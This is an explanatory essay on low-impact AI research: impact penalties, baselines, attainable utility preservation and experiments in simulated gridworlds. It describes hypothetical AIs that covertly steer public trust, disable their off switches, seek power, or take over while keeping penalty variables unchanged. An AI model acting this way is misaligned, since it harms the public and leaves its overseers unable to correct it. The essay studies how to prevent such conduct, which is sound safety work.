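# Whether an AI can pursue a goal gently enough to avoid drastic social change

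## What a gentle path to a goal would be

A gentle path to a goal is one that changes the rest of the world little, slowly or reversibly. AI safety researchers took up the idea because ordinary goals become dangerous when a powerful system pursues them literally. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of a system that could meet its goal of filtering spam from an e-mail account by shutting down the whole internet. The usual remedy is to add an exception to the goal for each thing the system must leave alone, but the list has to grow as the system becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a shorter request, that the system reach its goal and otherwise leave the world much as it would have been.

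Most people would know what it means to ask a robot in a room full of vases to pursue its goal gently. It is harder to say what that request means for a society, where some norms hold for decades and others, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes, change fast and often in jumps. It is also not obvious that a system that obeyed the request would leave a country's culture and institutions intact.

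In a hypothetical case, a health ministry asks an AI to raise uptake of a vaccine from 70 to 90 per cent of the population "with the least dramatic change". The AI has three plans, any of which would work.

- The mandate: the AI drafts a law that closes schools and public jobs to the unvaccinated. Parliament passes it within a month, and uptake reaches 90 per cent within a year.
- The messages: for ten years the AI writes to every hesitant person once a week, and fits each message to that person's worries.
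- The trust plan: the AI never mentions the vaccine. Over fifteen years it adjusts search results, clinic referrals and the lists of experts that journalists consult, until most people trust doctors and news sources that happen to favour vaccination.

### Five senses of "gentle"

"Gentle" could mean making a small total difference. Naiff and Goel (2023) start from this sense in *Low-impact agency*, where an action has low impact if it makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. Apart from raising uptake, the messages change opinions about one vaccine. The mandate adds a law, an office to enforce it and a lot of resentment. The trust plan also changes whom people believe about diets, wars and elections, so it is probably the least gentle. People could disagree about which of the other two is gentler, depending on whether they fear state compulsion more than the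 private persuasion of a million people.

Whether a path takes small steps depends only on its largest single act. Sending one letter to one person is a tiny act. Moving a clinic up a list of referrals affects thousands of people, and the mandate produces nearly all of its change in one vote.

Pace differs from step size, since a computer can take a million small steps in an afternoon. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the costs of a transition may rise with its speed, as some economists argue happened when Chinese imports hit labour markets, and that regulators, legislatures and legal systems might not keep up. Judged by pace, the trust plan is the gentlest of the three. But a slow path isn't necessarily safe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses a family of scenarios in which comparatively minor harms accumulate without any abrupt event.

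Judging by reversibility reverses the order. Parliament can repeal the mandate in a day, although nobody can undo the vaccinations. The ministry can stop the messages, and the opinions they produced will fade or meet counter-arguments. But nobody can order a population to trust its old doctors again. "Reversible" is also vague without a limit on the time and cost of undoing a change. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring the actions of AI agents, sets such limits by contract. Under its definition, an action bears side effects if it changes a listed part of the outside world and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change on its own within those limits. The list includes ledgers, databases and legal commitments, but public trust would be hard to add.

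The last sense is unobtrusiveness, the degree to which a change escapes notice. The mandate is front-page news. Recipients of the messages see only their own. The trust plan is barely visible. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss undetectability, a related but much stricter standard. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no evidence today could settle whether they existed, their impact was presumably very low. The trust plan might fail that test, because a historian with fifty years of opinion surveys could perhaps detect it, even if nobody who lived through it did.

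| Sense of "gentle" | Gentlest plan | Middle | Least gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small total difference | Messages | Mandate | Trust plan |
| Small steps | Messages | Trust plan | Mandate |
| Slow pace | Trust plan | Messages | Mandate |
| Reversibility | Mandate | Messages | Trust plan |
| Unobtrusiveness | Trust plan | Messages | Mandate |

Each plan ranks first in at least one sense of "gentle". The messages never rank last, so a committee might settle on them as a compromise. A machine will make that compromise only if someone has specified which senses count and how to weigh them against each other.

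### Why the wording matters to an optimiser

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score best on its objective. Anything the objective leaves out has no effect on the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) concluded that such a system may therefore cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. If the ministry's objective included only uptake, and predicted uptake was 90.2 per cent under the trust plan and 90.1 per cent with the messages, the optimiser would choose the trust plan, even if it had no interest in the news business.

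A side effect is a change that the system causes and that is not part of the goal it was given. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that show why "change as little as possible" cannot mean "change nothing". A robot crossing a room can take a few extra seconds to walk around a vase, so breaking the vase would be a side effect. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so breaking them is part of its goal, even though it is also permanent.

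In the vaccination example, busier clinics are clearly a necessary effect of reaching the goal, and a shift in newspaper loyalties is clearly an unneeded side effect. Changes in opinions about vaccines are harder to classify, because the messages plan works by changing them, but the ministry asked for vaccinations and said nothing about beliefs.

### The world to compare with

To measure a change, a designer needs a baseline to compare the actual world with. Most baselines rely on a null action, which counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the system off for one step.

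Suppose the ministry has chosen the messages and uptake is 80 per cent after five years, whereas without the AI it would have fallen from 70 to 66 per cent. We would judge what the AI has done differently against each of three baselines.

The starting state baseline is the country on the day the AI began, and the difference is 10 points. This baseline counts every change against the AI, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues call the resulting problem interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant. A dish is moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and a robot penalized for changes from the starting state takes it off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it, which is an irreversible change. In the vaccination example, a new political party or a religious revival would count against the AI, so it would score better by preventing them.

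The initial inaction baseline is the country as it would be if the AI had never acted. Against this baseline, the difference is 14 points, and the parties and revivals that would have arisen anyway no longer count. Armstrong and Levinstein use a close variant, the world in which the AI never switches on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the starting signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

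This baseline creates an incentive for offsetting, which means undoing the consequences of one's own actions to reduce measured impact, even when people wanted those consequences. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its measured impact. An AI that vaccinated people would have the same incentive to bring back every illness it had prevented. Some offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again before the wind knocks something over.

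The stepwise inaction baseline is the country as it would be if the AI had acted as it did until the latest step, then done nothing at that step. If the 14 points built up evenly, one week of messages accounts for about 0.05 of a point. Since each change counts once, when it happens, the AI gains nothing by undoing it later. This comparison can miss delayed effects. A vase that a robot has just placed on the belt is still whole when the two worlds are compared, even if it will break later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward, with the system inactive in each, and compare what follows.

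All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. An AI that had run a country's vaccination appointments for five years would be in a similar position, since people would miss their doses if it suddenly stopped.

With a society, unlike a vase, someone has to predict what would have happened if the AI had never acted, because nobody can observe it. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that the more precisely AI models measure a culture's present state, the less reliably they forecast its course, because the models now act within the culture. They draw an analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, so the claim is better read as a warning than as an estimate of the error. People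 can also drift away from the baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) takes as its baseline a person who acts without an AI adviser, and concedes that a person's unaided competence decays with disuse. Even the news that a ministry has such a system may change how people behave. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an early post on the subject, assumed that one could ignore the long-term social impact of deploying these AIs, and called this "a somewhat tricky point".

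Once the baseline is fixed, a deviation measure is used to calculate how far the actual world is from it. A measure that counted new laws would put the mandate far from the baseline and the trust plan at no distance. A measure based on surveys of public trust would nearly reverse that result. Choosing a measure can be difficult even for simple objects. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how one describes it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, required that the measure capture every change a person might care about without raising so many false alarms that no plan passes as low impact.

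### The penalty and its weight

Armstrong and Levinstein combine the goal and the restraint in one formula:

U = u − mR

Here u is the goal score and R is the impact penalty, which the system calculates from the baseline and the deviation measure. The weight m sets how much each unit of impact lowers U, and the system picks the plan with the highest U. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit, so that no enormous gain on the goal can outweigh an enormous impact. Krakovna and colleagues use the same structure but subtract the penalty at every step.

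As an invented example, suppose u ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher for greater uptake and earlier success. The mandate scores 100, the messages 80 and the trust plan 60. R, the total difference, is 40 for the mandate, 10 for the messages and 70 for the trust plan. Both u and R are zero for doing nothing.

| m | Mandate | Messages | Trust plan | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0 | Mandate |
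| 0.5 | 80 | 75 | 25 | 0 | Mandate |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 0 | Messages |
| 10 | −300 | −20 | −640 | 0 | Nothing |

The AI switches from the mandate to the messages at m = 2/3, where 100 − 40m equals 80 − 10m. Above m = 8, it does nothing.

If R instead measures obtrusiveness and everything else stays the same, the mandate's R is still 40 and the messages' is still 10, but the trust plan's drops from 70 to 2. At m = 5 the totals are −100 for the mandate, 30 for the messages and 50 for the trust plan. The AI therefore picks the trust plan, which had the lowest total when R measured total difference.

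Finding a good weight is also hard. The obvious procedure is to start with m so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until something useful happens. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might take a million steps with no effect, then skip the safe range on the next step and land in the dangerous one. This can happen in a slightly changed version of the example. If impact is again measured by total difference, and the messages score 70 on the goal and 27 on impact, the AI chooses them only when m is between about 2.3 and 2.6. A designer who lowers m from 3 to 2 would see the AI go straight from doing nothing to choosing the mandate.

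*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how much less help agents gave when they were penalised for causing harm. It studied language-model agents that do favours for one another's teams, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In test cases designed to invite harm, a penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the agents that had asked for help succeeded less often by the same margin. That penalty targeted a harm the experimenters could name, whereas R in the vaccination example has to cover changes that nobody has thought of.

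Researchers disagree about whether any R can do this. Some hope that low impact has what the Alignment Forum entry *low impact* calls "a simple core", which a formula or a manageable amount of training could capture without a list of human values. Others hold that no such core exists, because only human values can separate the changes that matter from those that don't. A third group would require the AI to ask permission at each step and remain open to correction, instead of trying to measure the size of a change.

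## The case that low impact can be defined without listing human values

Nobody can list every harm that an AI should avoid. A designer who tells a factory robot not to spill paint, break the conveyor belt or injure workers still hasn't told it not to block the fire exit. People who think low impact has a simple core believe the designer doesn't need the list, because the harms on it have something in common. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, observed that spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and that damage to a machine interferes with every product it could have made. The factory owners' real goal is probably among those that suffer, even if nobody has managed to state it.

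Turner and colleagues describe design as a repeated game in which people give a robot an objective, watch what it does and then correct the objective. If a factory robot goes to the wrong corner, they lose only a few minutes, but if it wrecks the machines, correcting its objective won't help because the factory is ruined. So the robot has the fairly modest task of preserving its ability to pursue the right objective later, which it may be able to do without knowing what that objective is.

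The argument looks strongest for catastrophes. An AI that seized the world's resources would disturb almost everything, so even a crude measure of impact might detect it if the measure covered enough of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein based several measures on this hope.

### Measuring change without saying what matters

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the fact that whatever an AI does or fails to do moves particles, and the resulting differences spread over time, with some becoming large. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks Alice over Bob partly because the breakfast included apricots. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many other small things could have swung the same election. They therefore compare the probabilities that one could have worked out in advance, rather than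 the outcomes themselves.

Their most concrete proposal is coarse graining, which means sorting possible worlds into cells and ignoring the differences within a cell. A very large number of measurable variables defines the cells. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. If V is the full list of values in a world, the penalty is

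R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

Here X means the AI's starting signal arrived, and "not X" means something blocked it. The AI estimates how likely each possible list of values is in each case, and R is the largest gap between the two estimates for any list.

The variables used to measure impact don't have to matter to anyone or be carefully defined. The "stock exchange" can be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, and if the exchange doesn't exist, the wire carries noise, which is good enough for sorting worlds. The protection comes from the number of variables. An AI might find a way to take over the world while keeping the Shanghai index where it would have been, but it would have to do the same for a billion variables at once. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked, so the penalty has to stop it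 before it takes control.

The simple form of the formula can miss a change to a single variable. Suppose thirty independent variables are each equally likely to come out high or low. They define about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one variable to come out high, half the cells become twice as likely and the other half become impossible. No cell's probability changes by more than about one in a billion, so R is practically zero. R approaches 1 only if the AI fixes nearly all thirty variables. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. Adding up the sizes of the changes over all the cells and halving the total would give 0.5 for the single forced variable, and a measure meant to detect one altered institution would need something of that kind.

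Another of their measures tests how much it matters to know that the AI was on. Imagine someone who already knows a batch of facts about the world and has a goal, such as more forests or fewer road deaths. If learning that the AI was on would change how well they expect the goal to turn out, the AI has had an impact on it. The penalty is the largest such change over a big set of goals and many batches of facts:

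R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not X)|

where u′ is one of the goals, S is a batch of facts and E is the expected score. Armstrong and Levinstein would like the set to include roughly everything that people may care about, and they suggest that an AI could choose it. This does bring human values back in, but it asks for less than a list of values would. The set has to contain people's goals somewhere among the others, and nobody has to say which ones they are.

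Undetectability, the standard that the forgotten Londoner meets, can also be measured. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of evidence from the world fifty years from now. They ask what proportion of the evidence the reasoner would need to tell, at odds of more than ten to one, whether the AI had been on. A higher proportion means a lower impact, so a designer would have to reverse the scale before using it as a penalty.

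An effect can go unnoticed by people without being lost in noise. The trust plan would escape notice while it ran, but its traces would survive in search logs and clinic referrals. Under this measure, an AI therefore gains nothing by hiding from the public unless the traces really disappear. However, no ideal reasoner exists, so the AI itself has to estimate what one would conclude.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing only the shapes of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, the future could go in many directions, whereas an AI that was optimising the world would concentrate the probability on a few. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between distributions, is infinite here because one distribution gives X a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. Bounded alternatives exist, but they worry that an AI might produce a distribution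 with the right shape and the wrong contents. They ran no experiments on any of these measures, so the case for them rests only on argument.

### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

An AI that changes nothing is safe but useless. Lowering the weight on its impact penalty until it acts can skip the range of weights at which it would act safely, and Armstrong and Levinstein also fear that such a range may not exist. People would report and argue about whatever the AI did, which might affect economic policy, philosophy and the later development of AI. If every useful act has large consequences of this kind, the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

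People can't describe in advance all the harms they want to prevent, but they can usually describe the one benefit they want, so the proposed solution is to exempt that benefit from the penalty. The simplest exemption is for the AI's message to its users. The penalty then compares a world where the AI produced the message with one where a random source produced the same message. This blocks every route of influence except the message, which can still be very dangerous.

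A more careful version exempts a specific result from the penalty. Suppose an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and its owners will announce in a year whether that stock beat all the others. Without the AI, a random pick would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The penalty compares a world where the AI's pick won with a world where a lucky random pick won. The owners get rich in both, so their wealth doesn't count as impact, but any other change the AI made to the world would.

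The health ministry could try the same with the announcement "uptake has reached 90 per cent". The AI would then have to make the country resemble one that had reached 90 per cent without it. That requirement would count against the trust plan, unless such countries usually got there through a similar rise in trust. But if uptake would otherwise fall to 66 per cent, the likeliest way of reaching 90 without the AI might be a deadly outbreak that frightened people into the clinics. The penalty would then favour a country that looked as if it had just had an epidemic. Armstrong and Levinstein require that the result not be too unlikely without the AI, and this example suggests that it should also not depend on a disaster.

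One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals splits a task between two AIs, Alice and Bob. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice computes one coordinate for the laser and Bob computes the other. Each AI's objective concerns only the worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate changes almost nothing, and the objective allows the AI to supply it. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. This works only while neither AI can observe the other. If Alice and Bob were robots in the same room, each would have to act as if the other were absent while seeing it, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect that the robots' behaviour would become undefined.

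### Counting lost options

Later researchers asked what an agent could still do in a world, instead of comparing whole worlds. An early version of this idea penalises an agent if it can no longer return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object that this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

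Their replacement, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach, or made harder to reach, compared with the baseline. They first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

reach(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum covers every way of acting. With γ = 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and an unreachable state scores 0. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

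d = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′; s) − reach(s_t; s), 0)

where s_t is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a box that stands between an agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so the older penalty is the same for both. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more because it puts more states out of reach. For example, if the corner push puts 40 out of 100 states out of reach and the push to the right puts 5 out of reach, the penalties without discounting are 0.40 and 0.05.

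### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner tried to penalise an agent's effects on the world directly and came to doubt that impact had a simple core. Penalising the agent for every effect would give it a reason to stop other people from causing effects, while penalising it only for its own would give it a reason to get other people to act on its behalf. Turner concluded that an event has a large impact on someone if it changes how well they can achieve their goals, and that physical effects were the wrong thing to count.

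Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, applies this idea to the agent's own abilities. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its real task, and the penalty for an action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for the null action. The agent never actually pursues the auxiliary goals. It only works out how well it could. In the version that Turner and colleagues tested, the agent then maximises

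R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is now the reward for the task, λ is the penalty weight (m in the earlier examples), and Scale is the total the agent could achieve across all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. AUP reduces to relative reachability if each auxiliary goal is to be in one particular state and the penalty counts only losses.

Turner illustrates the calculation with an example. An agent's task is to get a square painted. It can knock over a bucket next to the square, which paints the square, or walk through a one-way door into a closet. The agent also has four auxiliary goals, and each cell of the table gives the best score it could still reach on one of them.

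| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After painting | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The square is unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent is outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average change | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Turner's first version of AUP divides this average by an impact unit and by an impact budget. The unit is the penalty for some trivial reference action, such as making one paperclip, and the budget is the number of units the agent may use. In the example, the unit is 0.5 and the budget is 1. Painting achieves the task, so it scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet achieves nothing, so it scores 0 − 0.5/0.5 = −1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

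AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent's auxiliary goals are to stand in the left, middle or right square of a corridor, and it expects with 95 per cent probability that someone is about to switch it off. If it does nothing, it can expect to score only 0.05 on each goal. If it disables the switch, it can score 1 on each. The average change is 0.95, which gives a penalty of 1.9 after division by the unit of 0.5. No task is worth more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

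The same reasoning explains why supporters expect AUP to work without any knowledge of human values. Money, energy, freedom of movement and staying switched on help with nearly every goal, so an agent that gains a lot of power changes its scores on nearly every auxiliary goal, whichever goals are chosen. Turner came to see power-seeking as the worst part of goal-directed behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also includes the study of AUP.

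Someone still has to choose the budget. Turner proposed starting very low and raising it until the agent does something useful, which revives the fear of skipping the safe range. Writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, he worked out when that fear is justified. Call the inverse of the penalty weight the allowance, so that a larger allowance tolerates more impact. As the allowance grows, the agent starts to prefer a more harmful plan b to a milder plan a when the allowance passes

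(impact of b − impact of a) / (score of b − score of a)

In the first version of the vaccination example, the switch between the mandate and the messages comes at 30/20 = 1.5, which is the inverse of the penalty weight of 2/3 found earlier.

TurnTrout then gives a condition for a safety margin. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in score. If the reasonable plans have an impact of at most I, the agent will choose one of them by the time the allowance reaches I/0.3, or about 3.3 I. It can't choose a catastrophe before the allowance reaches 10 I. The second threshold is three times the first, so the designer can raise the allowance in careful steps and get a reasonable plan before a catastrophe becomes possible.

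This answers part of Armstrong and Levinstein's worry. The altered example, in which the safe range was only 2.3 to 2.6, fails the condition because the mandate has only about one and a half times the impact of the messages. But the guarantee depends on an impact measure that gives every catastrophe ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the dispute is over whether such a measure exists. The designer also needs a safe level of impact to start from, and TurnTrout suggests that of making one paperclip.

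### Experiments in small worlds

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in the sushi belt, vase belt and box rooms, using different combinations of baseline and deviation measure. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes and was repeated with 20 random seeds. They scored the results from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. Agents using relative reachability or AUP did well in all three rooms with the stepwise inaction baseline, but took the sushi off the belt with the starting state baseline.

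These results slightly overstate how well the penalties work. For each penalty and each room, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that did best on a performance score that was hidden from the agent and that a real-world designer would not have.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In each one, the agent earned 1 point for completing its task and received a hidden penalty of 2 points for a particular side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned random numbers to the states of the gridworld. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome.

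| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
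| AUP, without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Five random goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate. If abilities were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate". The result therefore supports the idea that protecting a few arbitrary goals can also protect an unknown one.

AUP's success on the five tests is weaker evidence that it is better than relative reachability, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass them all if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its room and planned nine steps ahead. The version that learnt by trial and error disabled the off switch, because it compared the effects of only one step and the shutdown came later.

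*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns lie in the way but do not affect its reward. To measure side effects, the paper runs the board for 1,000 further steps with and without the agent's actions, takes an average picture of the green cells in each case, and calculates how far the cells would have to move to turn one picture into the other.

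Their agents learnt the tasks but damaged the green patterns. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents made fewer clumsy moves, but further improvement at the task made them no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley then tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It helped somewhat on still boards, but the agents did nothing when it was weighted heavily. On boards with "spawners", which produce new cells at random, the penalised agent preferred to destroy the spawners, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale.

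AUP had required too much computation for worlds of this size. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, avoided this problem by using a single auxiliary goal that no person had chosen. Their agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learnt to compress each view of the board into one number, and that number became the goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could raise the number. For the final 3.9 million steps, it trained on the real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to raise the number. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

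| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns among spawners | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% |

Wainwright and Eckersley had found that greater safety nearly always meant lower performance, so it was surprising that the penalised agent did better on both in two tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have accidentally guided the agent's learning.

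The percentages deserve some caution because Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same boards they had trained on. In a separate series of runs on the first task, the standard version of AUP caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, so the figure of 27.8 per cent probably depends partly on the choice of boards. On two of the still boards, the simple penalty on changed cells caused fewer side effects than AUP, though it earned less reward. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one gave disappointing results, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. The results were also sensitive to the penalty's weight, λ. The penalty worked at a final λ of 0.1 and made the agent more cautious at 0.5, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

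### Later work and Turner's doubts

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's record of side effects to train a separate "virtual safety agent" that could transfer between tasks. This training requires the environment to provide a record of side effects, which a society does not provide.

Language-model agents pose a different difficulty, because nobody can calculate how well such an agent could achieve each of thirty auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists this among AUP's limits, along with having no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Its method keeps the form of the AUP penalty but computes it from the scores of a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and adjusts the penalty's weight according to how often things go wrong. Some of these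 overseers judge safety directly, so the method, unlike AUP, depends on human judgements about what matters.

Turner has become less hopeful about AUP as a restraint on advanced AI. He still thinks the concept may be sound, and that an impact penalty could help with small deployments, where the worst mistake might be a robot driving to the wrong end of a warehouse. But he thinks there is a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula captures the concept. He also expects competing developers to be tempted to weaken any safety measure that slows them down. If there are many powerful AIs and nobody knows how to align them, the first developer to set the impact allowance too high or drop the penalty could undo everyone else's precautions. He is also unsure whether restraining any single AI would stop a society from drifting, because that problem arises with many systems at once. He now values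 the research mainly for clarifying what people mean by impact and power.

Much of the work on AUP treats a reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner now calls a misconception. He thinks rewards shape an AI during training, and the resulting AI need not be trying to maximise them. If he is right, an AI trained with an AUP penalty may pick up cautious habits on its training boards without having any general aim of keeping its impact low. The SafeLife results are consistent with the agents having learned either the habits or the general aim, because the agents were run only on the boards they had trained on.

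### The vaccination plans under AUP

Suppose the ministry's AI has four auxiliary goals: filling clinics, selling newspapers, winning a referendum and predicting eclipses. After fifteen years of the trust plan, most of the population believes sources that the AI knows how to steer. Its attainable scores might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 for the clinics, from 0.5 to 0.8 for the newspapers and from 0.3 to 0.7 for the referendum, and stay at 1 for the eclipses. The average change is 0.25. The messages might raise only the clinic score, from 0.6 to 0.7, for an average change of 0.025. Judged as a whole, the trust plan would receive ten times the penalty of the messages, although hardly anyone would notice the plan and nobody had told the AI that public trust was valuable. Supporters of a simple core hope for this kind of result.

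Suppose the messages also persuade people to stop visiting village healers, and the festivals the healers led die out within a decade. AUP penalises a cultural change only so far as it alters what the AI could achieve. The AI can still fill clinics, sell newspapers, win referendums and predict eclipses as well as before, so the penalty for the lost festivals is zero. AUP would penalise the loss if drawing a crowd to the festivals were an auxiliary goal, but somebody would first have to realise that the festivals were worth including. Adding random goals might not help much, because the experiments suggest that such goals work by detecting changes that affect many abilities at once, and the end of a village festival affects very few of an AI's abilities. AUP therefore seems better suited to stopping an AI from gaining power over a country than to preserving the country's customs.

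## The case that minimal change cannot be specified without values

The AI incurred no penalty when the village festivals died out, because nobody had told it that they mattered. A supporter of AUP could try to fix this with better auxiliary goals, but critics suspect that the problem is more general. On their view, people can't say how large a change is until they have said what they care about, so a rule to "change as little as possible" relies on the same list of values that it was meant to replace.

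Yudkowsky assembled much of the case for this view without fully accepting it. He thought low impact might still be simpler than "avoid bad impacts", and he listed the difficulties any definition would have to overcome. For most of these difficulties, he took a plausible definition and worked out what a very capable AI would do to satisfy it.

### Effects that never stop spreading

One natural definition of minimal change counts the things an action affects, but that count is the same for a twitch of the thumb as for a war. The effects of any action keep spreading, and even the twitch eventually exerts a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy.

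Suppose the ministry's AI assigns an impact of 1,000 to every plan except doing nothing, while the goal scores stay at 100 for the mandate, 80 for the messages and 60 for the trust plan. If the penalty weight is below 0.1, the AI chooses the mandate. Above 0.1, it does nothing. No weight makes it choose the messages, because the penalty lowers the scores of all three plans by the same amount.

Yudkowsky worried that this fault might stay hidden during training. An early system might model the world as a few objects with a few causal links, so that in its model, walking around a vase would affect fewer things than breaking it. If the system later learnt enough physics to see that all its actions affect everything, the penalty would stop distinguishing between them, and by then the system might be too clever for anyone to switch off.

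A designer could measure the size of changes, rather than their number, by adding up how far every atom ends up from where it would have been under the null action. But if the AI came to believe that the world contained only quarks, a penalty on the movement of atoms would drop to zero. The measure would have to keep working after every revision of the AI's physics. It would also have to work on early systems that represent only chess moves, or nobody could test it.

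Even a stable measure of distance has trouble with chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny differences soon become large. A butterfly's wingbeat can decide whether a hurricane forms a year later. If the AI's ordinary activity will rearrange the atmosphere anyway, arranging it into a hurricane over a particular city adds very little to the total distance the air moves. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, asked Krakovna what separates the butterfly from the deliberate hurricane, except that people care about one and not the other. She replied that a useful measure probably cannot ignore human values.

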